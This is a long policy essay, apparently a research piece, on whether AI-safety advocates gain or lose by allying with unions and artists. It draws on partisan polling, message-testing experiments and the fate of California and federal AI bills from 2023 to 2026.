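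Others in the discussion accepted much of this but disagreed about what to do. One suggested that if the left would oppose AI anyway, safety advocates should spend their effort on the right. A quarrel among conservatives over visas for skilled foreign workers had shown that technology leaders didn't control the right. Another thought that organized labor, "whether left or right," was the natural home for people who lost work to AI, but suspected that effective altruists would stay away because they disliked labor politics. Someone also warned that many people on the left were turning "AI bad" into a belief that AI doesn't work, which would make them poor partners on superintelligence.

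If the split was bound to happen, safety advocates gained nothing by avoiding unions, since they would have lost the same Republicans either way. But this argument depends on events after 2023. That year, the heads of leading AI labs signed a statement about extinction and were dealing with a Democratic administration. Technology companies made their seven-figure donations to Trump's inauguration later, and Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) treats those donations as useful material for Democratic ads. A labor alliance in 2023 might have driven Republicans away before they had settled on a position.

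Safety advocates gained little from Republicans by keeping their distance from labor. The Blumenthal–Hawley plan to regulate AI never became law, and Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI even though no union had been among its main champions. Safety advocates kept their bipartisan reputation in those years, but it didn't win them a federal law.

### What voters in each party wanted

Majorities in both parties already favored caution in 2023. That July, Pew Research Center asked 3,813 adults who had heard of ChatGPT whether they worried more that government would go too far in regulating chatbots or not far enough, and *Most Americans haven’t used ChatGPT* (2023) gives the answers by party. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans Want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) draws on a survey of 1,006 adults that included a question on whether they would support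 "having a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence." The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, polled 1,001 voters with YouGov about a threat to human existence, and the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* gives the party figures.

Later pollsters asked about more specific policies. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) describes a survey in which University of Maryland researchers showed 1,202 adults the arguments on both sides, then asked for their views on a compulsory government test for AI that makes decisions in areas such as hiring and health care. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a "formal review process" for the most advanced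 models before wide release, according to the Star-Telegram. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research center that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago.

| Date | Source | Opinion | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Pew Research Center | Worry more that chatbot regulation won't go far enough | 59% | 75% |
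| July 2023 | Washington Examiner | Worry that AI threatens human existence | 78% | 75% |
| September 2023 | Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | Support a federal agency to regulate AI | 54% | 76% |
| August 2025 | Program for Public Consultation | Support a government test before decision-making AI goes into use | 84% | 81% |
| June 2026 | Star-Telegram | Support formal review of the most advanced models | 64% | 76% |
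| September 2026 | Labow | Think AI is developing too quickly | 54% | 76% |

Most Republicans took the cautious side on every question. The questions differ too much for the table to show a trend, and the 2025 test was for bias, legal violations and security flaws in decision-making software, which is very different from frontier models.

Questions asked repeatedly are a better guide to whether the parties are moving apart. In March 2024, 88 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans supported the government test, so by 2025 a 12-point gap had disappeared. Pew has also asked for several years whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that between 2023 and 2025 the share who were more concerned fell from 59 to 50 percent among Republicans and rose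 from 46 to 51 percent among Democrats. The parties ended up about equally concerned, but they were moving in opposite directions, as we would expect if the issue were starting to become partisan.

Confidence in the government to regulate AI seems to reflect people's views of the administration more than their views of AI. Under Biden in 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61 percent for Republicans and 74 percent for Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

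The 2023 Vanderbilt survey also suggests which kinds of campaign would have lost Republicans. When a question described a few technology companies' hold on computing power, 73 percent of Republicans agreed that those companies should be regulated as public utilities, close to the Democrats' 80 percent. When another question mentioned the objection that government was already too big, only 44 percent of Republicans wanted the government to have its own AI experts, compared with 82 percent of Democrats. The wording influenced both results, and Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator favors antimonopoly policy. Still, a union campaign against the power of big technology companies might have kept many Republican voters. The licensing system that safety advocates asked for in 2023 needed a government body to run it, so their demand risked looking partisan even without union support.

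AP-NORC's results also suggest that labor's main concern was fairly bipartisan. Similar shares of Republicans and Democrats thought that protecting workers should be a high priority in the government's approach to AI, and the same was true of keeping AI under human control. They differed more over environmental harm. On these figures, an alliance with an environmental group would have been more likely to look partisan than one with a union. But the pollsters didn't name a union in the question, and a Republican can want to protect workers and still distrust the AFL-CIO.

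### Republicans and Trump in 2026

Some conservatives joined safety advocates after unions were involved. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck backed the Pro-Human AI Declaration along with the teachers' federation, whose involvement doesn't seem to have bothered them. But they are commentators who don't have to win a general election or vote on a bill, so their support is weaker evidence of an alliance's appeal to conservatives than support from Republican officeholders would be.

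In mid-September 2026, after the heads of the major AI companies had called for slower development and federal legislation, President Trump denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers in a post. This gave Republicans a reason to stay away from AI safety, but some in close races called for caution anyway. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Senator Susan Collins on balancing AI's promise with its risks and the Senate candidate Mike Rogers as saying that "we must slow down development of AI." It also cites a poll in which 17 percent of Trump voters and 17 percent of Kamala Harris voters thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. In an AP-NORC poll that began about ten days after Trump's post, most Republicans still said AI was developing too quickly.

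Trump's own position kept changing, which shows that the Republican Party has not settled on a side. In June he asked developers to submit models for government review voluntarily. In October, weeks after the conspiracy post, the White House unveiled a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting the force commissioned a report on AI's risks, including the problem of controlling models. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that, the week the force was unveiled, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue."

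### The midterms

Democrats adopted the issue on a large scale in the 2026 campaign. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants them to keep doing so, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with paid messages about holding technology companies to account. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies had run two ads that mentioned Big Tech. According to *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026), they bought $4 million of AI ads in late October, aimed at Republicans in four House races. The forum writer of early 2025 had correctly predicted that opposition to the companies would settle among Democrats.

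But Republicans didn't take the opposite position. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, add that a Trump-backed political fund attacked Democrats for their links to data centers, and that Florida's Republican attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. On climate change, one party came to defend the industry that the other attacked, whereas in 2026 candidates on each side accused the other of being too close to the AI industry.

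Most of these messages were about the concerns of workers and parents. An ad in Montana featuring the safety researcher Paul Christiano did mention extinction, but extinction wasn't what drew campaigns in both parties to AI. A safety group that tried to seem neutral by not talking about jobs would have left out one of the least partisan AI issues.

The election is weaker evidence about what voters will reward. Less than half a percent of respondents in a *New York Times*/Siena poll named AI or data centers as the most important issue in their vote. Hashim concluded that AI hadn't decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. But The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Both could be right if AI mattered mainly by adding to worries about corruption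 and the cost of living.

The next split over AI may be within the Democratic Party. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party's large and varied new majority to fracture over AI under pressure to show results before 2028. Unions could make that split worse for safety advocates, since electricians and nurses would lobby the same Democrats for opposite policies on data centers.

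This evidence doesn't prove that Republicans would have tolerated a labor alliance in 2023. By 2026, a Republican who dismissed worries about AI had to fear an attack ad. In 2023, hardly any voters would have noticed, so a senator who disliked the coalition could have walked away without political consequences. The 2023 polls show that Republican voters were open to regulation, but not that they would have punished politicians for opposing it.

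### The anti-technology charge

A person can like nuclear power and self-driving cars and still want a pause on frontier training. Since the pause letter, safety advocates have tried to distinguish their position from opposition to technology in general. Allies who want to restrict image generators or require human drivers in taxis make that distinction harder to believe.

An alliance could put off engineers and AI enthusiasts, like the LessWrong writer who disliked the speeches at the London march. Such people may already be reluctant to protest. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting," according to Transformer. Safety groups still need these people because they can explain the risk to legislators and some work inside the labs.

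An alliance would also make donors nervous, since much of the money for AI safety has come from people who made their fortunes in software, as well as politicians who campaign on growth. Collins's formula of balancing promise and risk is easier to defend alongside a researcher who uses AI every day than alongside an illustrator who wants image generators gone. AP-NORC found that Republicans and Democrats gave similar importance to promoting innovation, so this problem isn't confined to one party.

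Safety advocates who favor an alliance can reply that opponents would call them names anyway, whether "doomer," for someone who exaggerates the danger of AI, or "Luddite," for someone who resists machines, usually to protect jobs. But an alliance with unions and artists would make only "Luddite" more believable. Barnett had applied "neo-Luddite" to the artists, not to people worried about extinction.

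Safety advocates faced both kinds of attack before any union had joined them. In March 2023 the AI ethicists whom the pause letter had cited complained of "fearmongering." That October the investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which listed "existential risk" among the names for what it described as a long campaign against technology. An alliance can also draw this criticism from fellow marchers. In February 2026 one of the London marchers complained about "Doomer" rhetoric from the platform.

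The attacks of September 2026 are the best evidence that a safety group can't protect itself from being called partisan or anti-technology by staying away from the Writers Guild. Trump was responding to people who run AI companies, whom nobody could sensibly accuse of hating AI. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to slow down on their own if they were worried. If they didn't, he wrote, their call for regulation would look like a bid to control the rules or "an election-season psyop."

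Even so, an ally can make an accusation more convincing. Trump spoke of a conspiracy against both AI and data centers, although most safety advocates care about training runs, and the campaigns against data centers come largely from people who live near them. A coalition that opposed both AI and data centers would have fit his description.

### Whether the charge cost anything

The public has shown little sign of being put off by calls to slow AI. In July 2023, 72 percent of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8 percent to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults and found that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, though about half now use chatbots. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

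The Maryland researchers came closest to testing the charge. Between 59 and 69 percent of their respondents found the arguments against regulating decision-making AI convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation. But 77 to 84 percent found the arguments in favor convincing, and 79 percent then supported a compulsory test. So the accusation appeals to many people without changing the result, at least when they hear both sides at equal length. An industry with a large advertising budget could make sure the public hears more of its own side.

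That budget did have an effect. Goddard (2026), in *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate*, quotes a *Politico* report that strategists in three top House races had advised candidates not to discuss AI regulation. The strategists feared that technology groups would spend heavily against the candidates, a risk that comes from opposing the industry and would exist with or without unions. By then the industry's main fund, Leading the Future, was already in trouble. It reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026, while funds that support AI safety had become a major force (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Leading the Future then lost the only competitive race it entered in November.

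These results concern regulation in general and don't show how adding an ally changes support. A researcher could test that by showing voters, donors and engineers the same testing bill, sponsored either by a group of computer scientists alone or by that group and a screenwriters' guild. Nobody seems to have run that experiment. A poll of the general public would miss some of the harm an alliance could do, because safety advocates in 2023 depended on a small number of rich donors and technical experts, and losing a few of those donors might have hurt them more than a small drop in public support.

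## Whether concern about jobs and art crowds out concern about extinction

An alliance could also have weakened public concern about extinction. People who hear a union talk about layoffs, or an illustrator talk about scraped pictures, might then worry less about extinction or be less willing to support measures against it. To test this, researchers would have to show one group a message about jobs or art and a similar group something unrelated to AI, then ask both groups about extinction. Finding that people worry more about jobs than about extinction wouldn't be enough to show this effect, because they may have felt that way before hearing the message.

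People might also keep worrying about extinction but do less about it. A voter who writes to her senator once a year might write about her job this year instead of extinction, even if she fears extinction as much as before. Concern, support for a policy and willingness to act can therefore change separately.

### Whether one worry displaces another

The largest of the relevant experiments tested the opposite effect, whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as AI ethicists had complained. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe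 made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with.

This result counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. If they did, more worry about catastrophe would have meant less worry about other AI harms. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as a reason to presume that claims of distraction are false. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

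Concern about jobs could still crowd out concern about extinction, because a strong worry is probably harder to displace than a weak one. An accountant who fears for her job won't forget about it after reading a headline about rogue AI. But if she feels only a vague unease about rogue AI, she might well stop thinking about it once her firm starts laying people off. Some of Hoes and Gilardi's participants read about immediate harms, so researchers could help test this by comparing how much those people worried about extinction with how much the others did. Hoes and Gilardi drew their main conclusion from the opposite comparison, though, and reading a few headlines is a much weaker experience than a year of union campaigning.

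There is some evidence that stories about particular harms make people more worried about AI overall. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories and rated their concern about AI risks before and after. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than statistical ones, apparently because readers found them more vivid. A story about a copywriter who lost her job to a chatbot might therefore make an audience more concerned about AI than a safety researcher's probability estimate would. But the experiment measured concern about AI risks in general, not about extinction, and participants who answered the same question twice may have guessed how the researchers expected their answers to change.

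Fear for jobs may even make people more open to concern about extinction. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a common mindset in which technology and humanity are opponents. People who think this way worry that AI will take jobs and make everyone lazier, and they find it harder to see how AI amplifies human prejudice. This mindset crowds out concern about bias, but extinction fits into it quite easily, so a worker who already sees AI as a rival may need less persuading that it could be dangerous. She may not understand the danger any better, which would trouble those who think public understanding must come first.

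All of these studies are about individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Unlike worry, these are limited. If unions and artists' guilds supply five of the six witnesses at a Senate hearing, extinction gets a sixth of the time, even if every senator and viewer fears it as much as before. Extinction lost ground in much the same way at the discussion after the London march. An alliance is therefore more likely to crowd extinction out of hearings and press releases than out of people's minds.

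### Which messages move people to act

Campaigners have also tested which worries are most likely to get people to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk did worst.

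Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the results varied more than the summary of the research suggests. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, though the researchers thought current events had probably helped. Safety advocates could therefore promote compulsory testing as a defense against such weapons, without mentioning extinction or adopting another group's cause.

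This kind of test can't show whether concern about jobs reduces concern about extinction. People had to choose between messages, so jobs could do well only if something else did badly. The ranking would be the same if everyone were very worried about extinction and slightly more worried about unemployment.

Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial that tested 11 arguments on 3,467 adults in Britain. According to its account in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, AI's environmental effects were the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses, which people mention most often without prompting, came much lower, and extinction came last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives some of the scores: 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction. The scores appear to be relative to the best argument, so 14 doesn't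 mean that 14 percent of people would act.

The American test had no environmental theme that could outperform jobs, which may explain why the two tests look inconsistent about jobs. Its focus groups also suggested why job messages might disappoint an organizer. People cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the risk to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Unions exist partly to turn that private worry into a collective demand, so a safety group would get less from the theme by simply putting "jobs" on its leaflets than by working with a union.

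In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab planned to record actions such as signing a petition, as well as what people said. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but signing a petition for regulation doesn't show whether someone moved by job losses would also support a pause on frontier training, which safety advocates need to know about an ally's supporters.

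Anger, rather than fear or anxiety, was the emotion most closely associated with action in the British trial. Extinction may have scored low partly because warnings about it give people plenty to fear but no past harm to be angry about. Artists have already been harmed, but none of the six American themes was about art, so the case for artists as persuasive allies is based more on this guess than on a test.

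An average can also hide a minority who feel strongly. PauseAI grew faster than ever after the alarming news of September 2026, but the people who signed up were such a small part of the public that a survey of a thousand people would have included hardly any of them. A message can come last in a national test and still be the best one for recruiting activists. Both tests also predate that news, so extinction might score higher today.

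It is harder to say what they imply about 2023. Fewer people had lost work to AI then, so a message about jobs may have been weaker, and the idea that AI might kill everyone was new to most of the public. The two messages may have been closer in strength, which would have given safety advocates less to gain from borrowing labor's message and less reason to fear that it would crowd out their own.

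### How extinction can rank last while a ban is popular

Polls seem to give a mixed picture. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries. Sixty percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs, while existential risk came last among their worries, according to Transformer. Yet in a February 2026 poll for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), 69 percent of 1,004 likely American voters agreed with the Pro-Human AI Declaration's conditional prohibition on superintelligence.

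These results are compatible because a ranking measures how worries compare, not whether people accept a proposal. Suppose a voter rates her worry about AI companions at 9 out of 10, about jobs at 8 and about extinction at 6. She ranks extinction last, but a 6 is still ample reason to want a ban on something that might kill her. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. When Clearer Thinking asked Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI in October 2025, most of the ratings were close together, except for higher ones for misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

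She might also support the ban just to protect her job, so the 69 percent can't all count as people who fear extinction.

Supporting a ban in a poll also takes little effort. Wiblin (2026) argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but that it "isn't yet extremely important to them." Seismic's respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public doesn't care much about an issue, officials and lobbyists largely decide the outcome. If so, 69 percent support might produce no law, and allies who made the public care more about AI could help even if they talked only about jobs.

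In the same poll, the pollsters asked about other principles from the declaration in the same format, and the responses suggest how firm the support was.

| Principle | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can understand, limit and override AI | 68% | 17% | 13% |
| Humanity stays in control and chooses what to delegate | 67% | 16% | 14% |
| Operators can promptly shut down powerful AI | 69% | 14% | 14% |
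| No AI that copies itself, improves itself, resists shutdown or controls weapons of mass destruction | 62% | 14% | 18% |
| No superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | 45% | 24% | 24% |

The prohibition had the least support of the five, and a quarter of voters weren't sure about it. Only 9 percent disagreed, but fewer than half agreed strongly, compared with more than two-thirds for an off-switch. Many voters may not have known what superintelligence was.

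The question's wording probably also raised support. Disagreeing meant, in effect, accepting that companies could build superintelligence before scientists thought it safe. The question left out drawbacks such as delayed medical discoveries or the chance that China would not stop. Including them would very likely have lowered support, though perhaps a majority would still have agreed.

Voters had also just answered six questions that each asked them to choose between two statements. In the last pair, one statement began "AI should serve people, not replace them" and included protections for children, families and privacy. The other was that AI should move fast and markets should decide what works. Eighty percent chose the first and 10 percent the second. Someone who wanted strict tests for frontier models but also narrow liability for companies had to pick a side. People like to be consistent,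 so those who had sided with human control six times may have been more willing to agree with a ban a few questions later. The statements for the other side proposed monitoring and quick fixes as ways to keep AI safe, so they were not caricatures. Still, the institute was promoting the human-control principles when it paid for the poll.

Another poll makes it less likely that the 69 percent was just an artifact of this questionnaire. Common Dreams reported that when the progressive firm Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters in September 2026, more than two-thirds supported Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence. But voters may care less about the ban than about having strong rules of some kind. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters who had to choose between policies picked mandatory safety and security standards whenever that was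 an option. A legislator could reasonably conclude that many supporters of a ban would be satisfied with standards.

Polls are even less useful for showing whether concern about jobs has displaced concern about extinction over time. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that Seismic found concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, say various polls show it holding steady at around 60 percent. Even if it did fall while worry about jobs grew, the two trends could have separate causes. For example, people might have become less afraid of losing control of AI because they used chatbots every day and nothing terrible happened.

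### Why a popular package can still lose its safety clause

Supporters of an alliance can also point to research on climate policy. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) asked Americans to choose between climate packages and found that adding economic and social programs, such as a job guarantee, raised support. A bill that combined compulsory testing of frontier models with protection for workers might gain support in the same way. But voters may see less connection between the two parts of an AI bill, because building wind farms creates jobs and testing models creates few.

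Even if the package were more popular, legislators might drop its safety clause. Suppose, with invented figures, that 55 percent of voters support a testing bill, 73 percent support a job protection bill and 75 percent support a bill that does both. The alliance would have raised support for a bill that includes testing by 20 points, but a committee chairman could remove the testing clause and lose only two. If AI companies objected mainly to testing, he would have a good reason to remove it.

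The opposite is also possible. If 70 percent of voters supported a bill with only testing, 60 percent supported one with only job protection and 75 percent supported one with both, dropping the testing clause would lower support by 15 points and dropping job protection would lower it by 5. The unions would then have more reason to worry about losing their clause. A survey of only the whole package can't distinguish these cases. Pollsters would have to show different voters the same bill with different clauses missing and measure how much support fell without each one.

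The Future of Life Institute's poll hints that the ban on superintelligence would be the vulnerable clause. Its broad statement about human control, children and privacy did not mention superintelligence and won 80 percent support, while the ban alone won 69 percent. The two questions had different formats, so the 11-point gap is unreliable. But a coalition could evidently win over most voters by campaigning on the broad statement alone, and voters who had never heard of the ban would not notice if negotiators gave it up.

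## What allies did to safety demands in legislation

There is often a record of who asked to remove a safety clause from a bill, even though voters may not notice the change. Labor, artists and other possible allies of safety advocates had some part in five measures from 2024 to 2026.

| Measure | What allies did | Catastrophic-risk provisions | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Actors' union and Hollywood figures asked the governor to sign it | Legislators weakened them after objections from AI companies | Governor vetoed it |
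| SB 53, California, 2025 | An economic-justice group co-sponsored it | Published safety plans and incident reports, but no audits | Became law |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Unions, musicians, child-safety groups and conservatives opposed it | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Unions and artists' groups opposed it | Safety plans, incident reports and audits | A narrower bill took its place |
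| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Its sponsor later adopted a change that allies had asked for | Much the same, plus emergency orders | Not yet law |

### California's safety bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and take reasonable care that it didn't help cause mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Its sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action (which campaigns mainly on incomes and corporate power) and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety.

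AI companies won the main changes. In August an Assembly committee removed criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety and a proposed state agency for frontier models. It also removed the attorney general's power to seek penalties for careless practices that had not yet caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic had asked for changes of this kind in July, and Wiener said he had accepted a number of the company's proposals.

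The actors' campaign for SB 1047 came in September, after the legislature had passed the bill. SAG-AFTRA wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to ask him to sign it, as did more than 100 film and television figures, including Mark Hamill and Jane Fonda. Legislators had already finished amending the bill, so the campaign could hardly have diluted it. Because the bill contained nothing about copyright, digital likenesses or acting jobs, they were supporting a catastrophic-risk demand for its own sake, less than a year after the actors' strike ended. That is good evidence that safety advocates could have found some allies in Hollywood in 2023. But writing a letter takes little effort, and nobody had asked the actors to give up anything for the bill.

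Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, as had several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. It is not publicly known how much their opposition influenced him, but his stated reasons did not involve the bill's supporters.

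Twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA wanted. One restricted contracts that let studios replace performers with digital replicas, and the other, AB 1836, protected the likenesses of dead performers. Nothing suggests that the union offered to stop supporting SB 1047 in return, and it kept urging him to sign it. Still, he could please the actors without giving safety advocates anything, which is a weakness of any alliance whose members have separate bills.

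In 2025 Newsom did the reverse, signing SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at a frontier safety law, on September 29 and vetoing SB 7 in October. SB 7, backed by California's labor federation, would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers. If one bill had combined the safety and labor measures, he would have had a reason to veto it in either year. His record gives safety advocates some reason to keep their bills separate while still trading support, though he might have found a combined bill harder to refuse.

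SB 53 is a weaker law than SB 1047 would have been. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, but doesn't impose SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. Before the final vote, legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) approves of the law's light touch but points out that Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a minimal document written in general terms.

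Economic Security California Action and Encode sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Both bills included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that appealed to people worried about corporate power, but CalCompute didn't displace any safety clause. SB 53 was weaker because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and then appointed experts whose report recommended transparency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so the industry was less united against it. The allies had at most a small influence on what happened to either bill.

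### The coalition that beat the moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Bullock describes the moratorium as a plan to override every state law written specifically for AI and replace them with essentially nothing. Its opponents therefore had no federal safety rules to argue about and only had to prefer the existing situation to the moratorium.

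The groups that opposed limits on state AI laws had different reasons. In a letter to the Senate, the AFL-CIO (2025) and other unions, including Actors' Equity and the American Federation of Musicians, warned about firing by algorithm, manipulated wages and deepfakes. Musicians also wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices from AI imitation, and child-safety groups wanted states to be able to regulate chatbots. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their states' powers, and populists such as Steve Bannon distrusted the technology companies. Safety groups wanted states to be able to regulate frontier developers.

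Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then proposed a compromise: a five-year moratorium with exemptions for some laws on children's safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. This could have split the opposition, because it gave musicians and child-safety groups part of what they wanted and gave AI safety advocates nothing. On June 30 the AFL-CIO (2025) urged senators to strike the whole provision instead, calling the compromise "dangerously worse than the original version." Blackburn abandoned the deal that night, and early the next morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

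Safety advocates would have had the most to lose if their allies had bargained separately. A law that spared the ELVIS Act but froze rules on frontier models might well have won enough Senate votes to pass. An alliance can therefore stop allies from accepting a deal that leaves safety out, although it can also require safety advocates to turn down a good offer.

The vote exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of a moratorium voted to remove it once they had lost. It is also unclear how much credit the unions deserve. Republicans controlled the Senate, so Blackburn's change of mind and the governors' objections probably mattered more than a letter from the AFL-CIO. Still, the coalition defeated a moratorium that AI companies and their investors had wanted.

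California enacted SB 53 three months later, and New York and Illinois passed their own frontier safety laws. The moratorium might have prevented all three, though the Senate version relied on withholding federal broadband money, and California might have turned down the money to keep its laws. Even so, safety advocates gained a good deal from this alliance without giving up any safety demand.

That November, Republican leaders considered trying again to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill (Alvarez, 2025). The AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to every representative to object, and Congress left preemption out after complaints from state legislators, attorneys general and the public.

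President Trump then acted without Congress. His December 11 executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some broadband funds to states with laws the administration considered onerous. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill died in the state senate in 2026 after the administration sent a letter about it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A coalition that can defeat preemption in the Senate has less power over a president who puts pressure on individual states.

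### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption of state laws, similar to the hypothetical deal used earlier to explain the loss of freedom to bargain.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bill that would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The plans would also have had to cover models that companies used only internally, including the risk that a model might escape oversight. Violations could have cost up to $1 million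 a day. The draft would have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that works on AI testing, and put it in charge of licensing independent auditors. In return, states would have lost the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

In *The Flood*, Leicht blames safety groups' alliances for how the groups responded to this offer. He liked the draft and thought its safety gains were real. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a leading safety advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht says the advertisements left out the draft's merits for safety and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

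Leicht thinks safety groups had bet that AI would become more prominent and Congress would offer a better deal later. They had also bet on the broad alliance that had beaten the moratorium. In his view, that alliance was very good at blocking proposals, but its unions, child-safety groups and populists would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow rules on frontier AI. He fears that safety's champions will come to act like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat," though he calls both bets reasonable.

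ARI's stated reasons for opposing preemption don't depend on its allies. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake." He argued that state laws now set a minimum that other legislators can build on, and that the draft would turn it into a maximum. He also said that states had acted for two decades while Congress stalled, and that they would need to respond to new harms from a fast-moving technology. Someone who cares only about catastrophe could make the same argument, since states had passed the frontier safety laws that the draft copied.

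The timing of the advertisements supports a different criticism, that ARI was ready to oppose preemption before it knew exactly what Congress was offering in return. Roll Call reported on the day the draft was released that ARI had started its Massachusetts campaign earlier that week. ARI could hardly have weighed the merits of an unpublished text in its first ads.

The leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions were blunter, answering "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. They called the draft a giveaway to AI companies at workers' expense and didn't mention its audits or its rules on catastrophic risk. This supports Leicht's claim that some allies gave those rules little weight.

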